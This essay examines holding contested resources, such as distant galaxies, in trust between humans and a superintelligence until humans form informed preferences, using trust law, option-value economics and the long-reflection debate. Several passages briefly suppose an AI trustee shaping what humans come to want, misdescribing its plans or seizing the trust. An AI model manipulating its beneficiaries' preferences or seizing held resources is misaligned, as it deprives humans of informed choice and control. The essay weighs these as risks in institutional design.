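# Holding contested resources in trust until humans can form informed preferences

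## What it means to hold a disputed resource in trust

In a trust, one party holds and manages property for the benefit of another. People mostly use trusts for children, pensions and charities, but trusts could also help if humans and advanced artificial minds one day have to divide goods whose worth humans cannot yet judge, such as distant galaxies or new kinds of experience. One response is to postpone the final division and hold some or all of the disputed good for humans until they know what they want from it.

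Suppose humanity and a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in every field, have equal claims to two distant regions of space, North and South. The AI can describe its plans in detail. In North it would build computers around the stars and run an enormous population of contented digital minds. In South it would use the matter to produce a kind of experience that no human has ever had. It is willing to take either region and leave the other. The humans have no plans and cannot say what either region is worth to them or which one they would miss more.

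This matters more if nobody could correct a bad division later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that probes from our solar system could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun puts out in a minute. They also suspect that a settled star system is easier to defend than to attack, because attacks over such distances would take many resources and bring little reward, and because a defender could fill the approaches with dust that would destroy a very fast attacker. This claim is shakier than the energy figure, since these reasons are suggestive at best and MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no canonical discussion of the question. But if they are roughly right, the first division could last indefinitely,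 even if it was made in ignorance.

The Treaty of Tordesillas is a precedent of sorts. In 1494, Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic and took one side each before either had a decent map of what lay beyond it.

### Why an ordinary fair division fails

Fair-division theory offers two main standards for judging a division. A division is proportional if each of n parties gets at least 1/n of the total value by its own measure. It is envy-free if no party prefers another's share to its own. Two children with a cake can meet both standards when one cuts and the other chooses. But both standards assume that each party already has a valuation, and the humans in this case have not yet formed one.

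Suppose the AI would get 50 points of value from either region. Humans would get 70 from one and 30 from the other, but they don't yet know which is which. If they choose now, they have an even chance of getting either region, so they average 50 points, and half the time they end up with 30 and good reason to envy the AI. If they wait until they know, they get 70 and the AI still gets 50. The 20-point difference is the option value of waiting, which is the expected gain from keeping a choice open until one knows more. Any value lost by waiting must be subtracted from those 20 points.

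One shortcut is to split each region in half. If the regions are uniform and value simply adds up, each side gets exactly half by its own measure, and neither has reason to envy the other, whatever the humans later turn out to want. For some goods this may be a good answer, with no need for a trust. But it leaves humans with 50 points when they could have had 70, and it fails for goods that lose their value when divided. It is also risky when one party knows much more than the other about what each half contains, because an AI that draws the line itself could give humans half the stars and still keep most of the value.

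The example also makes the humans' position easier by assuming they know the two possibilities and the odds of each. Someone who has no idea whether a region is worth 70, 30 or nothing cannot calculate an average.

### The child's inheritance

Trust law already deals with owners who are not ready to decide. If a woman leaves a house and some shares to her seven-year-old grandson, for example, her will might name his aunt as trustee, the person who holds and manages the property. The boy is the beneficiary, the person she holds it for. The aunt can mend the roof or sell a bad share without asking him. The will also sets a release test, the rule for when he may claim what she holds, which in this case is that he has turned twenty-one. The years until then are the holding period.

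A nervous grandmother might prefer staged release, in which the boy gets a third of the money at 21, a third at 25 and the rest at 30. If he has grown-up cousins who take their portions straight away, his portion is a reserved share, a part held back from the first division to meet a later claim.

Escrow is less flexible than a trust. A house buyer, for example, pays a deposit to a third party, who has little or no discretion and must pass it to the seller once a stated condition is met. This limit makes escrow harder to abuse than a trust, but it also makes escrow a poor fit for property that needs upkeep, because a holder without discretion can't decide to repair a roof.

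In the case of North and South, the trustee could be a person, a public body or an AI system, and the beneficiaries would mainly be humans who cannot yet value what it holds. The comparison with the boy is weaker here because the adults around him already know what money is for. They were once 21, so the aunt can make a fair guess at what will serve him, and his 21st birthday is a reasonable sign that he can judge for himself. No one has ever learned what a galaxy is worth, so humans might wait a thousand years and still have nobody who can judge.

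Moreover, the aunt doesn't want the house for herself, but the AI, which may well be the party best able to manage North and South, has plans for both. A closer comparison would be an aunt who inherits whatever the boy never claims and who also runs his school, where she can influence what he comes to want.

Galaxies may be more like money than this suggests. The essay *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* argues that a thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times the negentropy (loosely, usable energy) of one, and that negentropy is ultimately the source of years of life and computing power to think with. On that view, people can already value a galaxy as a stock of fuel, and more fuel is nearly always better. This seems right, and it would make the trustee's job easier. But it doesn't help anyone choose between North and South if the two hold the same number of stars,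 or decide how much a new kind of experience is worth.

### Why humans may be unable to value a good

Sometimes humans lack the relevant facts. They may not know how long the stars in North will burn, whether South contains life, or whether the AI has described its own plans accurately. More investigation would help if someone without a stake in the outcome did it, but distance limits how much. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, probes at 99% of light speed could visit the ten nearest star systems within about a decade, but would need 30 billion years to reach most of the reachable galaxies. Humans would have to rely on telescopes and inference for the far regions.

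Missing experience is harder to remedy. Somebody deaf from birth could read everything in print about music and still not know how much farmland to give up for a concert hall. The AI's plan for South puts every human in that position. Reading more about it won't be enough, but a sample might be, if there were a safe way to give one. Even then, the sample might change the person's tastes, so that any praise they gave it afterward would reflect slightly different preferences from those they had before trying it.

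People's moral views may also be unsettled. They could know every fact about North, and talk at length with digital minds like the ones the AI would create there, and still disagree about whether creating billions more of them makes the world better or whether untouched stars have value in themselves. Argument and time may bring them closer, but nobody can predict when, and there may never be a single human answer.

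A designer needs to know which of these problems is present. If the real doubt is moral, a trust that releases its property as soon as the survey data come in will release it too early. But requiring moral agreement could delay the release forever, even when telescope observations would be enough to settle the question.

It also matters which kind of preference the trust is waiting for. An informed preference is one that a person holds after learning the relevant facts. An idealized preference is one they would hold under ideal conditions of knowledge and reasoning, whether or not they ever reach those conditions. According to a newsletter from the research organisation Forethought, on many philosophical views what is objectively valuable is whatever people would want if they were ideally reflective. This makes idealized preferences appealing. But a trustee has to inform people and then ask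 them to learn their informed preferences, whereas it can act on idealized preferences just by predicting them, and might never ask anyone if it is confident enough in its predictions.

### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Joel Feinberg described a similar idea in a 1980 essay on "the child's right to an open future". Adults have rights, such as freedom of religion, that a small child cannot yet exercise. Feinberg held that the child has these as "rights-in-trust", which others must save for the child until adulthood and can violate before then. In his example, cutting off a two-month-old infant's legs would violate the infant's right to walk down the pavement, long before the infant could use it. A later article in educational philosophy, *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), describes such rights as "autonomy rights in escrow" and adds that the trustee guards them partly against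 the child. Similarly, a trust for humanity would have to guard the resource against human haste as well as against rivals.

Millum raises serious objections to Feinberg's argument in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. Feinberg's example of cutting off an infant's legs does little to show that future rights bind anyone now, because the act already violates the infant's present rights. The infant also loses a capacity, whereas most real disputes are about options. A right to own property, for instance, isn't a right to any particular piece of property. Millum also argues that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If a man lends his pen today, it makes no difference that he would have refused yesterday or would refuse tomorrow. A small child has no autonomous decisions yet to respect.

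This last objection is weaker against a trust for humanity, because many of its beneficiaries are adults who can decide today that they would rather wait. The point about property is stronger. Even if humans have a right to a future with real choices, that doesn't give them a right to South, or to half of the reachable galaxies. Somebody has to defend the size of the human claim on other grounds before a trust can hold anything. Millum also thinks Feinberg's method, applied consistently, would protect every option the grown child might permissibly choose, which he finds implausible. A milder version would need a further principle to identify the options that matter, and so would a cosmic trust.

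In *The Planetary Trust*, the lawyer Edith Brown Weiss (1984) applied the law of trusts to the Earth, treating each generation as both a trustee for later generations and a beneficiary entitled to use the planet. She developed the theory in a 1989 book, *In Fairness to Future Generations*, and Weiss (2008), in *Climate Change, Intergenerational Equity, and International Law*, sums up its three principles as comparable options, comparable quality and comparable access. Conserving options means keeping natural and cultural resources diverse enough for later people to satisfy their own values. This principle is relevant here because it doesn't require trustees to predict what those values will be. United Nations University's *Alternative approaches to intergenerational equity*, which sets out the same theory, describes such prediction as difficult if not impossible.

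The United Nations University text uses the example of a trust that owns shares in two energy companies and a computer company to distinguish options from quality. A trustee who swaps these shares for shares in worse companies in the same industries lowers the quality of the holding but not its diversity. A trustee who puts everything into one oil company may preserve the holding's value while destroying its diversity. An AI that looked after South by converting all its stars into one kind of fuel depot would make the second trustee's mistake, even if it kept careful accounts.

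The United Nations University text argues that conserving options need not mean freezing everything as it is, at the expense of people who are poor now. New technologies create options too, it says, so a generation may use resources as long as overall diversity is maintained, with extreme caution over anything unique. The theory offers less help with two other problems. A planetary trust has no final release, since each generation passes the Earth on to the next. The trustee also consumes the property it holds for others, which gives it the same conflict of interest as the aunt who wants the house. The text concedes that the rights of future generations have meaning only if the living respect them.

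The idea of pausing before a cosmic decision comes mainly from the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Their long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. The *Long reflection* entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, collects suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader aim. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he compares humanity to a teenager who has little idea what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. Someone would still have to hold resources such as galaxies while humanity decides what to do with them.

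Few authors discuss a trustee holding a contested resource for humans who can't yet value it, but some proposals come close. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) would have every departing probe carry an AI that enforces a short list of universal rules, and suggests delaying launches until people have agreed on those rules after enough reflection. It leaves open who gets which galaxy. *Stratified utopia* describes an outcome in which ordinary human values get the resources near Earth and exotic values get the distant galaxies. Nobody has to wait, but people who have not yet worked out what they might want from the distant galaxies could lose them. The closest proposal may be in the space supplement to AI 2040, a scenario of the coming decades. According to *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue*, the supplement suggests a staged release, with a tenth of all resources handed out immediately,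 another tenth after a hundred years, a third tenth after a thousand, and further tenths later.

### The decisions a designer faces

Anyone who wanted to build such a trust would have to borrow from all of these, and from the record of ordinary trusts. The decisions come in roughly this order:

1. Is waiting worth its cost? The option value has to exceed whatever humans and the AI lose by leaving the good undivided.
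2. How much should the parties hold back, and how much can they divide today?
3. How should the trustee look after the resource, when it can't be sure which features the beneficiaries will care about?
4. May humans sell their claims before they know what they are selling?
5. Who controls the trust, if the most capable manager is also a rival claimant?
6. What release test can do the work of a twenty-first birthday?
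7. How would anyone notice that waiting had turned into dispossession, the loss of real control over, or benefit from, property to which one still has a formal claim? A grandson of forty whose aunt still tells him he isn't ready has presumably reached that point, but it is hard to name the year in which he did.

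## Deciding whether waiting is worth its cost

In the 1970s, economists studied a smaller version of this problem, which was whether to develop a disputed piece of wild land. A developer who builds this year can't undo it, but one who waits can still build next year and may know by then how much people value the land wild. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, argued that the usual comparison of average costs with average benefits misses part of the value of leaving the land alone.

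### How option value works

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest case. There are two periods, and in each of them the owner can develop the land or preserve it. Development is permanent. In the first period nobody knows how much either use will be worth later, but everyone finds out just before the second period begins. If D is the later value of the land when developed and P its later value when preserved, then:

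option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

E is the average over all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The first term is what an owner gets on average by learning the facts and then picking the better use. The second is what an owner gets by picking, without learning the facts, the use that looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because an informed owner can always do what the uninformed one would have done. This holds even if the owner doesn't mind risk.

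Suppose a dam would be worth 60 in the second period, while the wild valley would be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances. The valley averages 50, so an owner who expects to learn nothing plans to build the dam and gets 60. An owner who waits to learn the valley's value keeps the valley half the time and builds the dam the other half, for an average of 80, so the option value is the difference of 20.

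This alone doesn't mean the owner should wait. If the dam would also earn 30 in the first period, building at once brings in 90 altogether, against 80 for waiting. If it would earn only 10, building at once brings in 70 and waiting is better. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule. The owner should act now only if the project's advantage over never doing it exceeds the option value plus the value of being able to do it later without new information. If the dam earns 30 in the first period, its advantage over never building is 40, the option value is 20 and the value of being able to build later is 10, so the owner should build at once.

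Economists also use "option value" for a second quantity. In the version that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck took from finance, it means the gain from waiting minus what one gives up by waiting, and it is zero whenever waiting is a mistake. Traeger, building on work by Mensink and Requate, shows that the two measures differ, although Fisher had argued that they are equivalent. For the 30-point dam, the older measure is 20 and the Dixit-Pindyck measure is zero. So a trust can have option value in the older sense, which is the one used here, even if nobody should set it up.

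According to the OECD, uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn must all be present. Each is a matter of degree. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, for example, says that how reversible an action is depends on how far its effects would fade by themselves and how far people could undo them if they tried. If the AI had to leave its region untouched for a century and hand it back on request, dividing now would be less final, so waiting would gain less. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also found that some of the theory's conclusions need changing when an owner can develop part of the land instead of all or none. Humans and an AI would have a similar option, since they could divide part of a galaxy cluster and leave the rest.

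### Who pays for the wait

In the example of North and South, the AI didn't care which region it got, so it lost nothing by waiting. Suppose instead that it values region A at 80 points and region B at 20. Humans will turn out to value A at 90 and B at 10, or the reverse, with equal probability. These numbers are again only illustrative.

If the parties divide now and the AI takes A, humans get B, which is worth 50 to them on average. If they wait until the humans know which region they prefer and the humans pick first, the humans always get the region worth 90 to them. The AI gets each region half the time, for an average of 50. Let d be the fraction of all value that the delay destroys.

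| Arrangement | Humans | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide now, AI takes A | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Divide now, half of each region to each party | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Wait, humans pick first | 90(1 − d) | 50(1 − d) | 140(1 − d) |

Compared with letting the AI take A at once, humans gain from waiting as long as d, the share of everything lost to delay, is below about 44%. But the sum of human and AI points rises only if d is below about 7%. The thresholds differ because the AI's loss offsets most of the humans' gain. Even if delay destroys nothing, humans gain 40 points and the AI loses 30, so the sum rises by only 10.

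Whether it's fair to make the AI bear the loss from waiting depends on what it was entitled to. If the proper default was half of each region, the AI was only due 50, and a delay that loses no value takes nothing from it. Waiting then raises the sum for any d below about 29%. An AI that believes it already owns A will see the same trust as an expropriation. The option value formula doesn't help here because it was built for a single owner.

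Adding the two columns also assumes that a human point and an AI point are worth the same. Each party has 100 points only because the example assigns them. If the AI's plans for A would create an enormous population of happy minds, perhaps its numbers should be ten times larger, and then waiting lowers the sum even if delay causes no loss. If its points should count a tenth as much, waiting raises the sum for any d up to about 39%. People who disagree about the moral standing of digital minds will therefore disagree about the trust, even if they accept every other number.

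One way around this is a deal that both sides would prefer to dividing now. If humans turn out to want A, they let the AI keep three quarters of it along with all of B. The AI then gets 60 plus 20, the same 80 it would have had from dividing now. Humans get a quarter of A, worth 22.5 to them, instead of B, worth 10. If humans turn out to want B, each side gets its favourite. Humans average about 56 points under this deal, the AI loses nothing, and nobody has to compare the two sides' scales. But A must keep its value when divided, and the deal works only if d is below about 4%. The humans' gain also shrinks from 40 points to 6, so most of the original gain was a transfer from the AI.

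### What delay destroys

How large d would be depends partly on physics. The expansion of space is accelerating, so light leaving Earth today will never reach anything beyond a certain distance. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts that distance at 16.5 billion light years and calls everything within it the affectable universe. The boundary is currently moving inward relative to the galaxies by about one light year a year, and whatever it passes becomes permanently unreachable.

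Ord calculates that each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach. The affectable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies, so the annual loss is about one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of them out of reach, 50 million years about 1%, and a billion years about 20%. These proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft at any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light. By these figures, the loss of galaxies alone would take roughly 350 million years to reach the 7% threshold in the example.

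The losses behind this average all fall at the edge of the affectable universe. A region near the boundary could become entirely unreachable during a wait that shrank the affectable universe by only a tiny fraction, while a region close to us would lose nothing. If A is remote and B is close, using the same d for both is wrong, and a party that wants A has reason to hurry. Ord's figures also assume the standard cosmological model, in which dark energy has a constant density and drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. Measurements fit that model so far, but he doesn't regard the question as settled, and without accelerating expansion these limits might not apply.

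Stars also burn while everyone waits, including those still within reach. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many lives their energy could have supported. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has roughly 10^13 stars. If a computer built around each star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10^17, then every second of delay loses about 10^29 potential lives. A more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star and no simulations, is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

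These numbers are less alarming as fractions. Stars emit less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their whole lives, according to Ord, whereas matter falling into a black hole turns about 5.7% of its mass into light. A civilisation that could get its energy this way would lose little by letting starlight go uncollected. One limited to solar collectors would lose more, but a star that shines for ten billion years gives off only about one part in ten thousand of its light in a million years.

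For some purposes, waiting might even help. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is getting colder. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the same energy could in principle power a trillion times as much computation as today, although it may be impossible to build hardware that works in such cold, and physicists have questioned the strategy. An AI that wants as much computation as possible might be happy to leave matter unused until then, provided somebody had secured it before it drifted out of reach.

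Starlight that burns unused during the wait is a loss to whoever would have used it. In the example, humans have no plans for either region, so at first almost all the forgone lives are ones that the AI would have created. Someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person harms nobody will put this loss near zero. Someone who wants the largest possible total of well-being will take it seriously, though Bostrom's own conclusion favours patience. He estimates that cutting the risk of extinction or a similar permanent catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

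That exchange rate makes a trust less attractive if waiting adds risk. Suppose a dispute over undivided galaxies adds a one in 10,000 chance each year that war or seizure destroys the arrangement's entire value. After a thousand years the accumulated chance is about 9.5%, more than the 7% in the example. Cosmic expansion would remove about one part in five million over the same period, so a designer should worry much more about keeping the peace than about receding galaxies. But the comparison should include only the extra risk from waiting, because dividing early could also start a war, particularly if humans later discovered that they had given away the region they wanted. A holding can also shrink relative to others if it sits idle while they grow, but that depends on how the trustee manages it.

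### People who cannot wait

A million-year delay is short on the scale of the universe, but an eighty-year-old would die long before it ended. Bostrom treats her case separately. On a "person-affecting" view, people's duties are mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway, so it matters whether people alive now live to benefit, not only whether humanity eventually reaches the stars. Somebody with this view has to weigh the risk that people die of old age against the risk that haste kills everyone, and Bostrom gives no general answer.

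He is also unsure how much those people would gain from a share of the cosmos. Extra money does little for people whose needs are already met, and Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn matter into longer lives and greater mental powers, and those benefits may not diminish in the same way.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum essay about when to build AI that can develop technology without human help, treats even a thousand years of delay as small compared with what humanity stands to gain. It concludes that the remaining arguments for haste mostly concern the health and lifespan of people alive today. The essay argues that few people seem to take those arguments seriously, since so few sign up for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. This seems like weak evidence, because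 someone could want a longer life very much and still think cryonics is a bad way to get it. One commenter who had turned cryonics down doubted that a restored brain would continue the same first-person experience and that the freezers would keep running through a period of upheaval.

Delaying the division of distant galaxies, however, is different from delaying advanced AI. The eighty-year-old needs medicine soon, and a trust over galaxies that no probe will reach for a billion years doesn't keep any from her. A trust over energy near the Sun might. A trust over a new kind of experience that people could try within the decade might also deprive living people, because those who die during the holding period will never have it. How much a trust harms living people therefore depends mainly on what it holds.

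For goods of that sort, the economic case for delay is weaker too. The "irreversibility effect" is the tendency of uncertainty and expected learning to favour putting off a permanent investment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people have a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which means they are very reluctant to accept less now in exchange for more later. Hungry people are like this, and so are dying people, with good reason. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in one direction. That includes the years people lose to waiting while a trust keeps the galaxies available.

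### Whether later deciders will choose better

These calculations assume that humans will eventually know which region they want. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) that they should at least know much more than they do now. If people had settled space a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Every past society would have made terrible mistakes on a cosmic scale while believing itself to be the exception, so it would be surprising if the present one were actually an exception.

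He also thinks that adopting the wrong moral theory could forfeit nearly all the achievable value. Totalists, who judge a population by its total welfare, might fill the universe with barely happy minds. Critical-level theorists, who count a life as a gain only if its welfare is above some threshold, could regard the same universe as a disaster. He suggests that the wait might be short, borrowing Forethought's argument that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand. None of this requires moral truth to be objective, he says, just as someone can think carefully about making a place beautiful without believing that beauty is objective.

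He replies that readers who doubt that reflection helps should want people to reflect less before big decisions, since we are unlikely to be reflecting exactly the right amount already. This shows only that some other amount would be better, not that much more would be. A reader's comment under the essay gives three reasons why much more might not be better. Humanity could die out while it reflects. Today's AI systems may lack the creativity for the job, so the thinking would proceed at human speed. And long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against the world.

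The point about speed matters less than it seems for lost reach, since by Ord's figures a thousand years of purely human thought would lose only a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies. It matters more for the yearly risk of war or seizure, which a ten-year reflection would mostly avoid. The worry about untested reasoning is harder to answer. Abolition came out of revolts, campaigns and wars as well as arguments, and people who had stopped everything to think about slavery might have learned less. The commenter would rather reflect while expanding. A trust over distant regions partly allows for this, because people can keep trying out ways of life near home while those regions are held in trust.

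Some writers in the effective altruism movement object to the argument that humanity should avoid extinction now because it can always choose to end itself later if its future turns out badly. They think this option value fails where it would matter most. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* gathers several versions of this objection. The post argues that in a future bad enough to deserve ending, the people or AI systems in charge would probably lack either the power or the wish to end it. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who add that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make worse decisions than people could today. But agents good enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly well anyway.

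Lukas Gloor, also quoted there, makes a similar case but thinks some option value remains, because there may still be harm to prevent even after careful reflection, and later people may discover considerations that nobody has thought of yet. A commenter also objects that the post's title is too broad, since its argument concerns extinction and not every attempt to keep options open. That seems right. A trust for humans only needs its beneficiaries to recognise which of two regions they would rather have and to be free to take it. They don't have to be altruistic enough to shut down their own civilisation.

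Even this may be hard to achieve. In the example, suppose humans pick their better region only three times in four. They average 70 points if delay causes no loss, so they still gain from waiting as long as d is below about 29%. But the AI still averages only 50, so the sum falls from 130 to 120. Even if delay causes no loss, humans would have to choose correctly more than seven times in eight for the sum to rise. If the AI can influence what humans come to want, their error rate could be much higher than honest confusion would produce.

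Humans may also never get to choose, because an AI might seize the trust first. If seizure would leave them with nothing and delay has no other downside, waiting is better than a secure 50 points now only if the trust has more than a 56% chance of surviving until release. But an AI strong enough to seize the trust could perhaps seize B from its human owners as well. The decision therefore depends on how much safer a region is in human hands than in a trustee's, and B might not be much safer if humans have no means of occupying it.

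Anthony DiGiovanni, whom the post also quotes, argues that if settlers leave before humanity has reflected together, the distances between their civilisations may make it very hard for them to coordinate afterwards. He uses this point against giving extinction risk priority, but it also supports waiting. Humans can at least argue with one another about A and B while they are still in one place. After a million years of spreading out, they may have no way to make a joint choice, however much each group has learned.

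One of the post's commenters thinks that option value is most convincing when the person waiting is also the person who will choose, and that humanity might well choose the opposite of what he would. The two-region example leaves this problem out because it treats "humans" as one party with one set of points. If someone alive today expects the people of the year 3000 to despise what she loves, she has a reason to want her share allocated now, even if waiting would be better for the people who eventually choose.

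## Choosing how much to hold back

Someone who distrusts the people of the year 3000 might still accept a trust if part of the resource reached her in her lifetime. So the parties have to decide how much to hold back. They could hold everything until humans have decided what they want, set aside a share for humans and let the AI use the rest, or release the whole resource in portions over a long time.

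### Holding back everything

The long reflection is the most ambitious plan of this kind. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without settling other star systems while they do so. He compares this to thinking before choosing a career. For a civilisation that might last billions of years, he says, tens of thousands of years are like a few minutes for one person.

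During the wait, MacAskill wants people to commit only to changes that look good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more cooperation. AI systems would supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for people to learn from. Humans would keep the final judgement about right and wrong, or hand it over very gradually. He thinks it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it.

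In one of the interviews, MacAskill also considers dividing everything at once. Each of ten billion people would get a ten-billionth of the universe and could then trade. He guesses this might be a thousand galaxies each, though by Ord's count of about 20 billion reachable galaxies it would be about two. MacAskill expects this to turn out pretty well, but he worries that if there is a correct answer about what is valuable, many of the owners might fail to find it.

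In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) doubts that any society could keep its options open for centuries, because people make many small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades these add up to changes that would be very hard to undo. A society that wanted to prevent this would have to control ordinary life far more tightly than one that only wanted to prevent nuclear war. Hanson thinks a power capable of that would count as a world government. He also expects people who grew up in a static world of discussion to see it as normal and even ideal, so a small group could keep the pause going forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

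Goldstein and Salib make a similar point in *Liberalism Forever* (2026). An economy that grows by 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, so people who wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for radical change would first have to stop the growth that causes it.

Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that the plan also puts its steps in an impossible order. Humanity is supposed to become safe before it makes irreversible choices. But ending the risk of nuclear war might take a global government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and creating either would be the sort of choice people were meant to reflect on first. Enhancing human intelligence so that people can reflect better would be the same sort of choice, as would lengthening human lives so that people see the end of the process.

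Stocker expects somebody to break the pause anyway. If the first group to explore the galaxy stands to gain a great deal, every group has a selfish reason to leave early, and once they all expect someone to leave, they have even less reason to wait. The pause could fail even if each group were unlikely to break it. Suppose twenty governments and companies could launch probes, and each had a 1% chance of doing so each year. The pause would have only about a 13% chance of lasting ten years. Stocker concludes that maintaining the pause would require authoritarian institutions.

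### How far the replies go

Ord asks for less restraint than his critics suggest. In passages from *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes, he wants humanity to be confident about the broad shape of its aims before each bold and potentially irreversible step. He also guesses that the safest arrangement would have only the binding international rules needed to stop one or two countries from putting everyone at risk.

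In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum thread about Hanson's post, one defender of the long reflection suggests that people could keep making changes that are very hard to reverse, provided that reversal remained possible in principle. Another commenter replies that reversibility depends on how much people would sacrifice to undo a change, and that if no sacrifice is too great, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. This seems right, and it means the defender must choose between a loose standard that permits almost everything, probably including the settlement of distant galaxies, and a strict one that forbids ordinary economic growth.

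Other commenters point out that most of human history was static and that many people dislike change. But Stone Age people stayed put because they didn't know how to do anything else, so their example doesn't show that a society able to launch probes could be held back from doing so.

Stocker himself thinks the best counter-argument is that the reflection might be short. All the thinking humans have ever done comes to roughly 10^36 operations, and a planet-sized computer could in principle perform 10^42 every second. If enough computation can settle moral questions, the work might take days. But somebody would first have to build the computer, and Stocker doubts that more computation would solve philosophical problems. Goldstein and Salib raise the further difficulty of what to do if a machine finished the reflection in an hour and produced a very strange answer. Society could force everyone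 to obey it, or let the machine argue its case like anyone else, in which case it might persuade nobody.

A pause might also make people worse at thinking. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, argues that without growth one person can usually gain only at another's expense. People then put their effort into politics and write moral arguments whose real purpose is to show that they deserve more. A trust could have the same effect even in a growing economy. If an argument about values can win someone a galaxy, they have a strong reason to find it convincing. A commenter on Larks's essay adds that people who reflect in a world without urgent problems may form different values from people who spent their lives fighting poverty or factory farming. The commenter doesn't claim that either set of values would be better.

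Most of these objections apply to stopping a whole society, which a trust over distant galaxies doesn't require. The economy on Earth could still grow 360-fold while South stayed undivided. Hanson accepts that we might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time so that people can think about especially important decisions. A commenter in the thread argues that no government could maintain a thousand-year ban on living past 120, because too many people would want to live longer, but that governments might manage to delay a technology that is very expensive and offers little to anyone's self-interest.

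Intergalactic probes fit that description fairly well for humans today but badly for an AI that wants as many stars as possible, so Stocker's worry about early departures still applies to a narrow trust. A single early departure could do a lot of damage because probes can build more probes and continue past the first galaxy.

### Freezing only the claims

MacAskill's more recent proposals are closer to this narrow kind of freeze. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he suggests delaying large-scale space settlement and the claims that would come with it. Governments could ban certain uses of space resources or allow them only with multilateral approval. They could also start with norms or non-binding agreements between pairs of countries.

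Some of these rules would take effect only when a trigger occurred, such as the space economy growing to 1% of the Earth's, or the start of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. MacAskill also suggests adding a clause to new space laws and treaties that would require international agreement before anyone could travel beyond the solar system or own anything there. Another version would permit such travel only for verified scientific purposes.

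MacAskill thinks governments don't discuss these questions seriously because they consider rapid expansion into space within the next few decades extremely unlikely. A trigger is appealing because a government with that view gives up almost nothing by signing a rule now that applies only if that view is wrong.

The Moon Treaty has a similar structure. O'Brien explains in *Beyond UNISPACE* that the treaty doesn't impose any particular regulation on space commerce, but requires countries to create rules as the need arises, partly to share the benefits equitably. O'Brien thinks the need has now arisen, partly because many commercial startups are targeting the Moon and other space resources. The formula's weakness is that somebody has to decide when the need has arisen. A threshold of 1% of the Earth's economy is easier to check, but a company just below it would already own a fleet and would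 still have a strong incentive to dispute the accounts.

To avoid a permanent freeze, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution and law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and these took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary start helped bring in countries other than the United States.

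An expiry date would address Hanson's worry about a permanent pause, because a small group could no longer prolong the freeze by blocking every vote to end it. But a party that would do well in a free-for-all could refuse to renew the freeze and wait for it to lapse. The agreement therefore has to specify what happens if the parties can't agree on renewal. If each side received half of every region, for example, neither could gain by stalling unless it preferred that split anyway.

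MacAskill doesn't expect the world to choose delay. He thinks widespread settlement may happen only a few years after people realise it is coming, and that the likely default is "seizers keepers". A freeze on distant galaxies also doesn't cover the solar system, where the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country or company that captured much of this energy could outgrow everyone else and then ignore any agreement about the galaxies.

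Even a short delay would be a major political achievement. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which is a recommendation rather than a forecast, describes the American and Chinese governments taking decisive action to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. But failing to delay settlement might rule out reflection later. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if rival groups rush to settle beyond Earth without much governance, humanity could find it far harder to agree on a period of reflection at all.

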